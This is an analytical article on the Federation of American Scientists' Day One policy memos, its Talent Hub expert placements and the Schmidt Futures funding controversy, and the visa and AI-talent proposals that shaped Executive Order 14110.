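# The Federation of American Scientists' policy memos on AI and emerging technology

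## How the Day One Project turns ideas into policy memos, 2019 to 2024

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonprofit policy organisation in Washington, D.C. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded it in 1945, and for decades it worked mainly on nuclear weapons, arms control and government secrecy. Since 2019 it has also run the Day One Project, which helps people outside government write short policy proposals and get them to officials who could act on them. The proposals, which FAS calls Day One memos, cover most of science and technology policy, from artificial intelligence and immigration to housing and extreme heat.

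The Day One Project's name refers to a president's first day in office. FAS planned to have 100 science and technology proposals ready for whoever won the 2020 election, and looked for ideas that either party could adopt. John Holdren, President Obama's former science adviser, co-chaired the effort, according to VentureWell, a nonprofit that supports inventors. *Today's policy, tomorrow's reality* (2020), by the consultancy Luminary Labs, describes the January 2020 launch. Anyone could fill in an online form with three questions (what is the problem, why does it matter, what is your idea for taking action), and the organisers would choose a group of respondents for a 45-day sprint with veteran policy experts.

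Besides taking ideas through the form, FAS held workshops with more than 250 veteran policymakers within about a year. Many of the workshops were off the record, and together they covered nearly every federal agency with a large science mission. FAS used them to collect ideas, lessons from past failures and notes on which posts the agencies struggled to fill. The project therefore drew from the beginning on both newcomers with ideas and people who had already worked in the White House. In 2021 FAS started the Talent Hub, which places outside experts in agencies. *About the Day One Project*, a description FAS wrote that year, lists eight foundations as partners, among them Schmidt Futures, the Ford Foundation and the Kavli Foundation. Daniel Correa, the project's director, was by then also acting president of FAS.

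### From application to publication

An author starts with a short application. FAS long asked for a description of at most 350 words, plus a few sentences on the challenge, the opportunity and the plan of action. Its current guidance, *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, lists five things an author must supply:

- a concise summary of the idea, with any supporting research
- the problem in society that it addresses
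- the reason to act now
- the intended customer, and the specific steps that customer would take
- what becomes possible if the idea is carried out in full

An idea customer, a term borrowed from business, is the official or body with the power to carry out the proposal. For example, if an author wants the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sign a particular finding on lead pollution, the customer is the head of the EPA, not "the government" in general.

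In *"Ghosts" Making the World a Better Place* (2024), a set of letters in the journal Issues in Science and Technology, the director of the Aspen Institute's Tech Policy Hub explained why newcomers find this hard. Policy schools teach students to write for a client, and assume that they have one or will soon have the connections to find one. An engineer in Silicon Valley with a view on AI policy usually has neither a client nor those connections.

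FAS staff then choose among the applications. They reviewed submissions weekly in early 2024, according to the Day One Project's *Changing Policy from a Noun to a Verb*, and now review them monthly. FAS gives no acceptance rate in its guidance to authors. Accepted applicants can work alone through the Open Call, which runs all year, or join an accelerator or sprint, in which a group writes on one theme for a fixed period. FAS lists programmes on Chinese chipmaking and extreme heat, several on AI, and a 2026 sprint for the state of Colorado.

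Coaching takes a few hours a week for 4 to 12 weeks. At a minimum, authors exchange drafts and written comments with FAS staff, and some programmes also require training sessions. An earlier estimate was 10 to 15 hours in total, so the longer programmes now take much more time. Most authors seem to take part for the influence and the training, though a 2025 call for AI memos offered $2,000 per finished memo.

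After publishing a memo, FAS takes it to people who can use it, a step it considers decisive. Staff introduce authors to these idea customers and sometimes invite the customers to events. A technology accelerator in 2021 produced 18 proposals from more than 30 authors and closed with a showcase at which the acting general counsel of the Commerce Department spoke.

### Policy entrepreneurs and policy windows

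FAS calls an author who keeps going at this stage a policy entrepreneur, meaning someone who develops a policy idea and keeps working with officials to get it adopted. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in the 1980s. He noticed that chances for change open briefly after an election, in an annual budget round or during a crisis, and that the people who benefit from these policy windows have often been pushing the same solution for years. Erica Goldman of FAS, in *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs* (2024), accepts this account but argues that the skills are fairly easy to teach. Her main example is Julian Elliott, an Australian doctor who spent years building a system for continuously updating medical guidelines, which Australia could use immediately when COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

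Elliott's case is a slightly awkward fit for a course of 4 to 12 weeks. Goldman herself says that policy entrepreneurs take decades to cultivate, so the memo is better seen as a starting point.

*How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity* (Ngun and Young, 2024), published a week before the 2024 election, is FAS's most practical statement of the doctrine. It gives authors five pieces of advice. The first is to build coalitions before a new president takes office, because presidents have the most political capital in their first 100 days. The second is to have data and an implementation plan ready, and perhaps a fallback way of presenting the idea, because a transition team that asks for ideas will not wait while someone thinks one up.

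Their third point was that a proposal should be versatile. The same proposal can be presented to one official as a matter of jobs and to another as a matter of fairness, and if it cannot pass alone, it may fit inside a bill or report that the government has to produce every year. Fourth, authors should work out who gains and who loses, and talk to those people early. Finally, they should keep revising, since officials and their priorities change.

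This advice accompanied Day One 2025, a second round of the original plan. FAS opened the call in March 2024, again before the presidential election was decided, and more than 100 people took part. The timing was looser than FAS advised. Of thirty memos that FAS lists in its *Day One 2025* collection, eight are dated after the inauguration on January 20, 2025, the latest on March 13. Another memo, from December 2024, recommended fixed-price contracts at USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the new administration dismantled within months.

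### The parts of a memo and its length

A typical memo opens with a summary that names the action and who should take it. The next section, "Challenge and Opportunity", gives evidence that the problem is serious and that something can be done. The "Plan of Action" follows, usually as a numbered list of steps with agencies, sums and dates attached. FAS wants memos that give decision-makers what they need to act, rather than papers that only raise awareness of a problem.

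FAS's *Democratizing the policymaking process*, a page still in use in January 2025, described the memos as two to three pages long and under 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed. But the memos advertised on the same page had listed reading times of 6 to 12 minutes. The thirty memos in the Day One 2025 collection have a median reading time of 9 minutes. The shortest takes 5 minutes, and one on manufacturing takes 29.

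The memos did not get longer over time. FAS's *Publication Archive* lists memos from April 2020 with reading times of 13 and 16 minutes, longer than nearly everything in the 2025 list. In its current guidance, FAS asks only for a "concise proposal" and sets no word limit.

A busy official will probably read the summary and hand the rest to an assistant, who will find the detail more useful. A thousand words is enough to propose an agency but hardly enough to explain where it should sit, under which legal authority it should operate, and what it should cost in its first two years. The best-known Day One memo covered all of this in more than twice the permitted length.

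### What FAS counts

FAS gave its fullest tally in March 2024, when it opened the call for Day One 2025. Since the first batch of memos, it had run 18 accelerators, whose 183 participants produced 132 more memos and recommendations. A few months earlier, Goldman had put the total published at more than 300. The first hundred memos and these 132 add up to about 230. Memos from the Open Call may account for the difference, but FAS does not say.

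FAS says the project has "inspired over $2.6 billion in federal investment", along with eight federal initiatives and four executive actions. It publishes the dollar figure without a breakdown, and "inspired" could mean anything from drafting the text of a law to having said something similar beforehand.

ARPA-H, a new health research agency that FAS counts among its successes, could account for nearly all of the money. Congress gave it $1 billion for fiscal 2022 and $1.5 billion for 2023, but it is unclear whether FAS includes that $2.5 billion in its total. If it does, all the other memos together account for roughly $100 million. If not, they account for the whole total, which would be far more impressive.

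The larger gap is that FAS does not publish a list of its memos with the outcome of each, including those that led to nothing. It names perhaps half a dozen successes, and names them often, but its web page could look the same whether ten memos out of 300 had succeeded or a hundred. Without such a list, nobody can say whether writing a Day One memo is a good use of an expert's time, or which kinds of memo tend to work.

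Even a full list would not separate whether a law, budget, order, rule or agency practice adopted a memo's recommendation from whether the memo contributed to that adoption. Public records can usually settle the first question. The successes FAS cites help illustrate the second.

### ARPA-H

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health funds risky medical research and is modelled on DARPA, the Defense Department agency behind the early internet. DARPA hires programme managers for a few years at a time, lets them choose projects, and pays through milestone-based contracts that they can cancel. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, mostly awards grants through committees of scientists, which critics think favour safe projects.

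Geoffrey Ling, a neurologist who had run DARPA's biology office, and Michael Stebbins, a former White House science official, argued for a new health research agency in *Creating the Health Advanced Research Projects Agency (HARPA)*, one of the earliest Day One memos, in 2020. They wanted the agency to report to the health secretary or an assistant secretary, outside NIH's chain of command. They suggested a budget of at least $100 million in the first year and $300 million in the second, rising later to several billion. They said the president could either order a blueprint and then press Congress for a law, or put the money in a budget request, in which case an appropriation alone would be enough to create the agency.

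ARPA-H was created through the budget route. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023) reports that President Biden requested $6.5 billion for the agency in his fiscal 2022 budget. In March 2022 Congress provided $1 billion, ten times the memo's minimum, before it had passed any law defining the agency. Congress passed that law in December 2022 and provided a further $1.5 billion.

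Ling and Stebbins got about half of the independence they wanted. The House voted for a separate agency, the Senate bill put it inside NIH, and the final law made it part of NIH but had its director report to the health secretary. Congress also kept it off the NIH campus, exempted it from NIH peer review, and generally barred it from hiring people who had worked at NIH in the previous three years.

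This is a clear case of successful uptake, but FAS gives the memo too much credit for the idea. When Ling testified to Congress in 2022, FAS announced in *Day One Project Contributor Dr. Geoffrey Ling Will Testify Before Congress* that he had "first called for" the agency in the Day One memo two years before. That is wrong, because Axios reported in 2017, in *The pitch for a health DARPA*, that Ling was already promoting a HARPA, with the same name and separate chain of command as in the memo, at $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Bob Wright, a former chief executive of NBC, was the main force behind the campaign. He had recruited Ling to design the agency and hoped Ling would lead it, and he told Axios that they had already been to the White House and to Congress.

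The Suzanne Wright Foundation kept promoting HARPA through articles and videos, and the Congressional Research Service cites its website as an example of the early advocacy. Biden was promoting the idea on the campaign trail by August 2019, before the Day One Project opened its form to the public. In April 2021, other supporters of federal research encouraged him in a *HARPA Support Letter* (2021). The pandemic also helped the case for the agency, because the new mRNA vaccines relied partly on DARPA-funded work. ARPA-H's *Our Story* dates the first calls for the agency to between 2017 and 2020 and credits scientists, policymakers and nonprofits in general.

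The memo may still have contributed something. It made a detailed design public months before a new administration took office, and the legal route it proposed turned out to be the right one. But its most likely reader already favoured the idea, and its authors could probably have reached the transition team without FAS. The case fits Kingdon's account of advocates who wait years for a policy window very well, but it is weak evidence for FAS's other message, that great policy can come from anywhere.

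### Leaded fuel and non-compete agreements

Lauren Shum, an engineer, looks like a better test because she was closer to the outsider FAS hopes to help. Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded petrol and are the largest source of lead emissions in the United States. Shum's memo, *Support Electrification at Regional Airports to Preserve American Competitiveness* (2021), was mostly about electric aircraft and airport chargers, for which she wanted at least $10 billion. As part of the third item in her plan, she asked the EPA to issue its final "endangerment finding", a formal decision that a pollutant threatens public health, which obliges the agency to regulate it. According to Goldman, Shum took the memo to meetings with EPA officials. The EPA issued the finding in October 2023, and FAS said her memo laid part of the groundwork and "helped spur" it.

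That wording is more careful than the claim about Ling, and it may be true. But Shum's own footnote for the request cites a letter the EPA administrator sent in January 2015, so the question was not new to the agency. Earthjustice (2022), an environmental law group, traces the decision to a petition it filed in 2020 for community groups, together with a California county and a Wisconsin town. It also points to two decades of pressure from activists before the finding. Shum's meetings may have contributed, but nobody has shown how.

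The EPA said at the time that the finding neither banned nor restricted leaded fuel. According to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), neither the EPA nor the Federal Aviation Administration has announced the scope or timing of the rules that must follow.

Even the uptake did not last for the proposal to ban non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival firm. The law professors Lemley and Lobel (2021) published *Banning Noncompete Agreements to Create Competitive Job Markets* two days after Biden's inauguration. The Open Markets Institute, with trade unions and more than 60 other signatories, had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for a nationwide ban almost two years earlier in its *Petition* (2019), and nineteen attorneys general (2019) had backed the request.

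In March 2024, FAS described the proposal as "now partially implemented". At that point the FTC had proposed a ban on noncompete clauses but not adopted it. It adopted the rule the following month, but a federal court in Texas blocked it in August, two weeks before it would have taken effect. Under new leadership, the FTC voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals, and it removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026. The Regulatory Review's *A Nationwide Ban on Noncompete Clauses* (2026) calls the ban "effectively dead".

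## Placing experts in government and the dispute over who paid, 2021 to 2023

By 2021, FAS thought that many agencies lacked the staff to carry out a Day One memo, even if an official liked it. It began placing experts in government through the Talent Hub while continuing to publish memos. FAS calls each placement a "tour of service", and the programme's web page is titled *People are Policy*.

FAS made the wider argument in *Technical Talent Strategies to Build Capacity, Accelerate Priorities and Drive Change* (2021), a list of fourteen proposals. President Biden's budget offered money for climate, the pandemic and the economy, but FAS argued that "hollowed out agencies" lacked the people to run the programmes. Among other things, it wanted the administration to:

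- fill more than 5,000 posts by the end of 2021, after updating its assessments of the skills each department lacked
- let agencies use the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for new government computer systems, to hire the people who would build them
- set aside 10–15% of agency posts for interns and recent graduates
- hire about 1,000 permanent staff in 2021 through a process in which specialists in the field assess the applicants
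- persuade at least 25 companies to pledge leave for employees who want to spend time in government

FAS published the list on October 25, 2021, which left the government about two months to fill the 5,000 posts. The text was probably written some months earlier, because it calls the fiscal 2022 budget "recently released".

The clearest example of the government taking up a proposal was the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists. FAS wanted at least 50 fellows at work by spring 2022, but the government planned to start with 30 across five agencies. ITPro traced the idea to an earlier Day One proposal in *White House launches tech fellowship program to tackle key issues*. The corps outlasted the administration that created it, and Robles (2026) reported in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* that it graduated its largest class so far in July 2026.

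### How an IPA assignment works

FAS could place its own experts in government under an existing law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. The Act lets a federal agency borrow someone from a state or local government, a university, a tribal government or a nonprofit, but not from a company. Congress designed it mainly for exchanges with state and local government, but by 1975 most agencies were using it to bring in academics and nonprofit staff, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024).

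The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets out the rules in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The agency borrowing the expert and the organisation lending them sign a written agreement, which does not need OPM's approval. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by another two. The expert must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position, and should be able to return to the old job or a similar one.

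Most borrowed experts are on "detail", which means their home organisation still employs them. The agency can reimburse all, some or none of their salary. OPM says the side that benefits more should pay more, but allows exceptions when an organisation cannot afford its share. Other experts receive a temporary appointment, which makes them federal employees until the assignment ends.

On either arrangement, the expert can lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but cannot rate, reward or discipline federal staff. Detailees have less power still. The Partnership's guidebook says they cannot sign documents or issue grants or policies. A detailee can therefore draft a policy, but a federal official has to approve it. (Of course, whoever writes the first draft often has a good deal of say in the last one.)

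Experts placed in government are mostly subject to the same ethics rules as ordinary federal employees. In *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*, Cusick (2006), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, reminded agencies that every provision of the executive branch's conduct standards applies to detailees. The criminal laws on conflicts of interest also apply. One of them bars experts from working on a matter in which they, their immediate family or their home organisation have a financial interest.

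Neither OPM nor the Partnership mentions the home organisation's donors when describing that ban. But most federal programmes have no legal authority to accept gifts, so a foundation that wants to support an assignment gives the money to the home organisation instead. The Partnership warns that such a grant must not create a conflict of interest or the appearance of one, and that agencies should not use an IPA agreement merely to keep a suspect donation "off the books". The guidebook leaves it to each agency's lawyers to decide when a donation is suspect.

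### The Talent Hub and its fellows

FAS launched the Talent Hub's main programme, the Impact Fellowship, in March 2021. Its first fellow, John Whitmer, had worked in educational technology for more than 20 years. He went to the Education Department's research arm, where one of his projects was to evaluate whether AI could score a national school exam. In FAS's interview with him, *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*, Whitmer recalled that the department was already doing plenty of innovative work, and that the barriers to change often came from good intentions.

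According to the *Impact Fellowship FAQ* (2023), FAS staff screen applications, interview some candidates by video and send the agency a list of finalists, from which the agency makes the final choice. Fellowships usually last a year. A pool of grants from more than 20 donors funds them, although an agency can also pay part of the cost.

Part of the FAQ is hard to reconcile with OPM's rules. FAS says that most fellows are contractors, who get an extra $2,000 a month instead of benefits such as health insurance, and that it places them through mechanisms such as the IPA. But OPM requires a borrowed expert to have held a career position with the lender for 90 days. FAS does not explain the discrepancy, though there may be a good explanation, since agencies have other ways to bring in outsiders.

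According to Impala's profile, *Federation of American Scientists*, FAS reported 10 government placements for 2021 and 50 by mid-2023, when it had also won the largest federal grant in its history, to run a food systems fellowship for the Agriculture Department. By its 80th anniversary in 2025, it counted more than 100 placements.

At least six of the early fellows went to the Energy Department to work on clean energy. Others joined the departments of Agriculture, Education and Transportation, and the Federal Trade Commission. Two placements were close to FAS's policy agenda. One fellow went to the White House budget office to strengthen technical hiring, the subject of the October 2021 proposals. Another went to US Citizenship and Immigration Services to work on immigration policy and AI. These two placements are consistent with FAS wanting people in place to carry out its ideas, though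 FAS has not shown that either fellow put a particular memo into effect.

### Schmidt Futures and the White House science office

One of the donors was Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic firm of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and a large investor in technology companies, including several in AI. His firm is a limited liability company rather than a registered nonprofit, so it could not itself lend people under the IPA, but it could give money to FAS.

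On March 28, 2022, Politico reported on Schmidt's links to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and helps steer AI policy. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*, more than a dozen OSTP employees had been associates of Schmidt, and his charitable arm had indirectly paid two of the office's staff. OSTP had also tried to get Schmidt's foundation to pay others. Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, said these arrangements had caused significant ethical concerns. She later filed a whistleblower complaint.

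The best-documented case is Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. In an internal email of August 2021, an OSTP official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff, who would join the office as an FAS "Day One" fellow. After six weeks, Aidinoff became OSTP's acting chief of staff and the fellowship ended. Republican Senator Grassley (2023) quoted the email from Politico's report and questioned why the Energy Department was finding money for a White House post.

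In a second article, on December 22, 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials through FAS. Some worked at the White House and others elsewhere in the government. White House officials had sometimes treated FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable, and a conference programme listed an Education Department fellow as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow".

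This was more sensitive than an ordinary grant because Schmidt held stakes in Google, the defence AI contractor Rebellion Defense and other AI companies while publicly urging the government to spend more on AI. Winters (2022) argued in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, that the OSTP links added to Schmidt's already significant influence on federal AI policy.

### The replies, and what the documents show

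Schmidt Futures answered the first article on the day it appeared, in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022). The firm said it was one of 20 contributors to the Talent Hub, that a neutral party distributed the money according to agencies' needs, and that it had no control over appointments, policies or which agencies benefited. OSTP kept full discretion over whom it hired and what it decided. The White House also denied any influence on policy. After the second article, a spokesperson for Schmidt said that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements", as The Washington Times (2022) reported.

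This defence has considerable merit. Schmidt Futures pointed out that the government had used pooled philanthropic money to staff its agencies for more than 25 years, and that the 1976 law creating OSTP calls for the director to draw on private organisations. Agencies also make the final choice in FAS's selection process. Most importantly, nobody has identified a decision that a fellow changed, or tried to change, for Schmidt's benefit.

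The claim about control over appointments is a bit weaker. The August 2021 email links a named donor to a named person, which should not happen in a neutral pool. It does not show that Schmidt Futures picked Aidinoff, and officials seem to have taken the initiative. But they evidently knew whose money it was, and that could affect how an official treats a donor even if the donor never asks for anything.

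Schmidt Futures being one of 20 contributors also does not show that its share was small, since it could have given 1% of the money or 90%. The statement does not give the firm's share, and the firm did not have to disclose its grants.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, published two days before Politico's second article, went much further. The watchdog group counted at least 24 fellows and accused Schmidt of using FAS to install allies who could advance his financial interests. Its evidence on the money and personal ties is fairly strong. FAS listed Schmidt Futures first among its 2021 funders, and two of the firm's executives spoke at the Day One Project's launch. The chairman of FAS's board, Gilman Louie, had served on the national AI commission that Schmidt chaired. Around the time of Politico's first article, FAS removed from its online list a fellow who worked at Schmidt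 Futures.

The group's evidence on motive is weaker. It notes, for example, that fellows at the Energy Department worked on clean energy and that Schmidt had invested in clean energy startups. But he had investments in energy, biotechnology, defence and AI, so almost any science post in government would have overlapped with his interests. The overlap is therefore little evidence of why FAS placed a particular fellow. It does make potential conflicts hard to avoid, which is a reason to publish who funds each fellow.

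A funder could also influence which ideas FAS promotes. Schmidt Futures paid for a Day One project on reforming the Pentagon's budget process. The project was to produce a list of candidates for a government commission on the subject. FAS and Schmidt Futures also proposed that the Commerce Department coordinate policy on the bioeconomy, meaning industries based on biology. Shared staff and opinions could explain this agreement as well as money could, and funders usually choose grantees who already agree with them. Similar questions apply to FAS's later partnership on AI with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

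### Senator Grassley's request

On January 10, 2023, Charles Grassley wrote to ten federal bodies, including OSTP, the Energy Department and the Federal Trade Commission. He asked OSTP for a list of everyone working there on an IPA assignment, the names of those whom FAS paid, their written agreements, and all communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures. He also asked how the office checked for conflicts of interest. The deadline was January 24.

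These records could have settled much of the argument, because an IPA agreement must state the goals of the assignment, who benefits, who pays and how the conflict-of-interest laws apply. No agency appears to have published an answer. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, wrote at the time in *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* that the inquiry was unlikely to get far because Democrats controlled the Senate.

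The legal question continued to draw attention after the news coverage ended. *Governing by Assignment*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, describes IPA assignments as an important way for agencies to cope with an inadequate workforce, and one that legal scholars had overlooked even as members of Congress questioned its legality.

### After the federal job cuts of 2025

The second Trump administration changed the problem the Talent Hub was meant to solve. The government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). After four years of bringing experts into agencies, FAS also began helping them find work elsewhere.

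FAS and Georgetown University set up fellowships for nine people with federal experience. In September 2025, FAS supported a job board for departing federal staff. Janani-Flores and Yohannes (2025), who had both recently left the Commerce Department, announced it in *Innovation Ecosystem Job Board Launches to Connect Federal Talent to Opportunities*. The board lists jobs at regional technology clusters that the government had helped to fund, in fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology. Anyone can apply, and FAS offered to point out suitable former officials to employers. Janani-Flores and Yohannes called the board an experiment and asked users whether it worked.

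The administration found that it was short of technologists, and in December 2025 it opened applications for a new Tech Force, with a target of 1,000 hires by the end of March. FAS had wanted the government to hire the same number of permanent experts in 2021.

FAS still listed the Talent Hub on its website in October 2026, but the program now also recruits for posts outside federal agencies. In autumn 2025 FAS advertised two 24-month fellowships in a state government, one of them for an *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow*, paid $164,000 a year, to help the state build and run AI systems. In spring 2026 it sought a *Congressional Fellow*, paid $154,000, to spend a year in the office of a member of Congress under FAS sponsorship. The fellow's work would include helping to develop legislation, with AI among the suggested subjects.

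## Divyansh Kaushik's work on visas, AI talent and national security, 2022 to 2026

FAS staff also argued for visa rules that would keep more foreign experts in the country. Much of this work came from Divyansh Kaushik, FAS's associate director for emerging technologies and national security. He has a doctorate in AI from Carnegie Mellon University and had lobbied Congress on defence, science and immigration.

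The Federation of American Scientists' profile page, *Divyansh Kaushik*, lists twelve pieces from August 2022 to October 2023, including a study of how the National Science Foundation funds trustworthy AI. FAS labels them as blogs, issue briefs, reports and one policy memo, and none carries the Day One Project label. Because they are staff briefs, they provide little evidence about whether FAS's coaching of outsiders works, but they do test whether a short proposal to a named agency can change policy.

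### The argument from AI talent

Kaushik mainly argued that the American lead in AI depends on researchers from abroad, which makes visa rules part of the competition with China. In *Unlocking American Competitiveness*, his October 2023 analysis for FAS, he wrote that 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States but only 20% took their first degree there. Among the top 0.5% of researchers, the figures were 65% and 35%.

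Kaushik did not name the study behind these numbers in his text, and when he repeated them to the Senate in 2024, he cited the FAS article. Later figures are consistent with them, though. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, reported that about 72% of elite researchers have a foreign first degree. Wang and Turner Lee (2025), in *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership*, reported that seven in ten full-time graduate students in fields related to AI come from abroad.

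These figures show how much the United States could lose if foreign researchers stopped coming. They are less useful for judging a particular reform, because the researchers arrived under the rules that Kaushik wanted to change.

### The Exchange Visitor Skills List

The J-1 visa, which admits exchange visitors ranging from camp counsellors to professors, is the clearest test of his work. Under section 212(e) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, some of these visitors must spend two years in their home country after their visit before they can get permanent residence or certain work visas. The rule covers people whose visit was funded by the US or their home government, foreign doctors in clinical training, and anyone whose country "clearly" requires their skills, according to the State Department's Exchange Visitor Skills List.

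Congress applied the two-year rule to every J-1 visitor in 1961 and narrowed it in 1970. The State Department published the first list in 1972 and expected to amend it every year if necessary. The list in force in 2023 dated from 2009.

In *State Department Must Urgently Update the Exchange Visitor Skills List*, published on May 11, Kaushik and Sykes (2023) asked the department to remove China's science and engineering fields from the list and to update it regularly using data. They noted that China was on course to produce twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States by 2025, and led in 37 of 44 critical technologies by one Australian count. Yet computer science was still on China's list, so American law required Chinese researchers trained at American universities to return home. They added that China had begun refusing to support waivers of this requirement.

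In their brief, Kaushik and Sykes did not estimate how many people the list affected or propose criteria for a new one. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice published the first estimate in *Expelling Excellence* (2024). Using government visa records, they found that the list covered 35,000 to 44,000 highly skilled visitors in an average year from 2014 to 2023. They had a full breakdown by country, field and programme type for only five countries, so they estimated the rest from the visitors' fields and checked that the method was accurate for those five.

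President Biden took up the issue in Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on October 30, 2023. The order gave the Secretary of State 120 days to "consider" new criteria and "consider publishing updates" to the 2009 list, according to the text reproduced by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA). It did not require the department to change the list, but the department sent a rule to the White House for review in March 2024. According to Kreighbaum (2024), *Exchange Visa 'Skills List' Update Finishes White House Review*, the review finished on November 13, eight days after Donald Trump won the presidential election.

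The new list took effect on December 9. In its *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024), the State Department set out a test based on national income per head, adjusted for local prices:

- Countries below $7,500 stay on the list.
- Countries between $7,500 and $15,000 stay on only if they are small or have lost many people to emigration.
- Countries above $15,000 come off.

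The State Department removed China, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia from the J-1 skills list. Bloomberg Government's *Exchange Visa Skills List Updated with Eye on Foreign Talent* (2024) counted 35 removals, including China, while Mondaq's *State Department Updates J-1 Skills List* counted 37. The change also freed people from the removed countries who had arrived under the old list from the requirement to return home for two years, unless another part of the rule covered them.

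The department left forty-five countries and territories on the list and did not revise their fields. Nigeria's fields still include AI, for example, so a Nigerian AI researcher on a J-1 visa must still go home for two years.

### FAS's share of the credit

Kaushik and Sykes got everything they asked for. The department removed China entirely, though they had asked it to remove only the country's science and engineering fields, and promised a review every three years. Their brief came more than five months before the executive order. Kaushik's analysis of the order appeared on the day Biden signed it but called it "upcoming", so he had probably seen a draft or been in touch with people who had.

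But FAS was one of several advocates. Jeremy Neufeld and Amy Nice of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy, also worked on the list. In March 2024 the immigration law firm Fragomen sent the White House reviewers a seven-page letter, *Improving the Exchange Visitor Skills List*, with a much fuller version of the argument about China. Its author, Bo Cooper, drew on research by a fellow of the Institute for Progress and copied the letter to Julie Stufft, the State Department official who later signed the notice.

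The criteria look more like those in Clemens and Kerr's *Modernizing US Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024) than anything in the FAS brief. Clemens and Kerr proposed sorting countries by income and adjusting for population and the share of skilled workers who leave. But they published in September 2024, six months after the State Department had sent its rule for review, so either their ideas had circulated earlier or the department's economists reached similar ones independently. Clemens and Kerr also wanted to shorten the list of fields for each country, which the department did not do.

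FAS therefore deserves some credit for raising the issue early and picking the right target. But nobody has shown that its brief led to the clause in the order, and the detailed design seems to draw little from the brief. It was similarly hard to credit ARPA-H to a memo, although in this case FAS at least published the idea before it reached the government.

### The order's other visa provisions

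Kaushik's October 2023 analysis also covered the rest of the order's visa provisions. Most of his estimates count everyone in a visa category, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast of how many people would benefit.

Foreign students can often stay in the United States after the visa in their passport expires, but they need a new one to return from a trip abroad. The order asked the State Department to consider letting J-1 scholars and science and engineering students on F-1 visas renew without leaving the country. Kaushik thought this could help almost 450,000 students, some of whom were flying home for a ten-minute interview. A government advisory committee had suggested the change in January 2008. The department ran a small pilot in early 2024 for workers on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled employees, but does not appear to have extended it to students or scholars.

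**H-1B rules.** Kaushik counted more than 500,000 H-1B holders who could benefit from easier job changes and more predictable renewals. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security changed the visa lottery so that registrations from several employers no longer improved a person's odds, and it completed the wider rule that December. The changes were a success, but the department had proposed them before Biden signed the order.

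**Schedule A.** An employer who sponsors a worker for a green card must normally show that no qualified American is available, a process that took about 300 days on average. Schedule A exempts certain occupations from that test, and the government had not changed the main list since 1991. Employers filed over 86,000 applications for the ordinary test in the first three quarters of fiscal 2023, and Kaushik thought a longer list could cut that number significantly. The order asked only for public comments, which the Labor Department requested in December 2023. No new list seems to have followed.

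The O-1A is a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability", while EB-1 and EB-2 are green card categories for people with outstanding records or advanced qualifications. Kaushik complained that the criteria favoured winners of major awards, and few young researchers have won one. He predicted a "surge" of applications if officials changed the criteria, but gave no number. Under Biden, immigration officials issued guidance more favourable to applicants. In January 2025 the American Immigration Lawyers Association could not say whether that guidance would stay in force, and its status in late 2026 remains unclear.

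Kaushik also suggested admitting elite AI researchers on parole, a discretionary permission to enter without a visa, and reissuing green cards that earlier administrations had failed to use, with 300,000 as a hypothetical number. The order did not mention either step, and neither appears to have happened.

### Interview waivers

The call to extend interview waivers came from an earlier memo, *Visa Interview Waivers after COVID* (Neufeld, Nice and Kaushik, 2023). During the pandemic the State Department let more people renew visas without an interview. Before August 2020 the old visa could have expired no more than 12 months earlier, but by 2021 the limit was 48 months. Neufeld, Nice and Kaushik noted that 48% of temporary visas in 2022 were issued without an interview. That is over three million visas, many more than any other provision could affect.

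They proposed keeping the waivers until at least 80% of applicants in the main work, student and exchange categories could get an interview within three weeks. This was better than simply requesting an extension, because it set a condition for ending the waivers. On security, they pointed out that applicants still went through fingerprint and name checks, and that a consular officer could always insist on an interview.

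The department kept the 48-month window in December 2023. On February 18, 2025, under Trump, it returned the window to 12 months and required the new visa to be in the same category as the old one, as Zaman explained in *Updates to Eligibility for Interview Waiver Applications at U.S. Consulates*. In September 2025 it ended waivers for most students, scholars and skilled workers, so the memo's main recommendation lasted less than two years.

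### After the order's revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he issued an order telling agencies to review everything they had done under it, and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with American dominance in AI. As Wang and Turner Lee pointed out, the new order kept Biden's aim of AI leadership but dropped his aim of attracting foreign talent.

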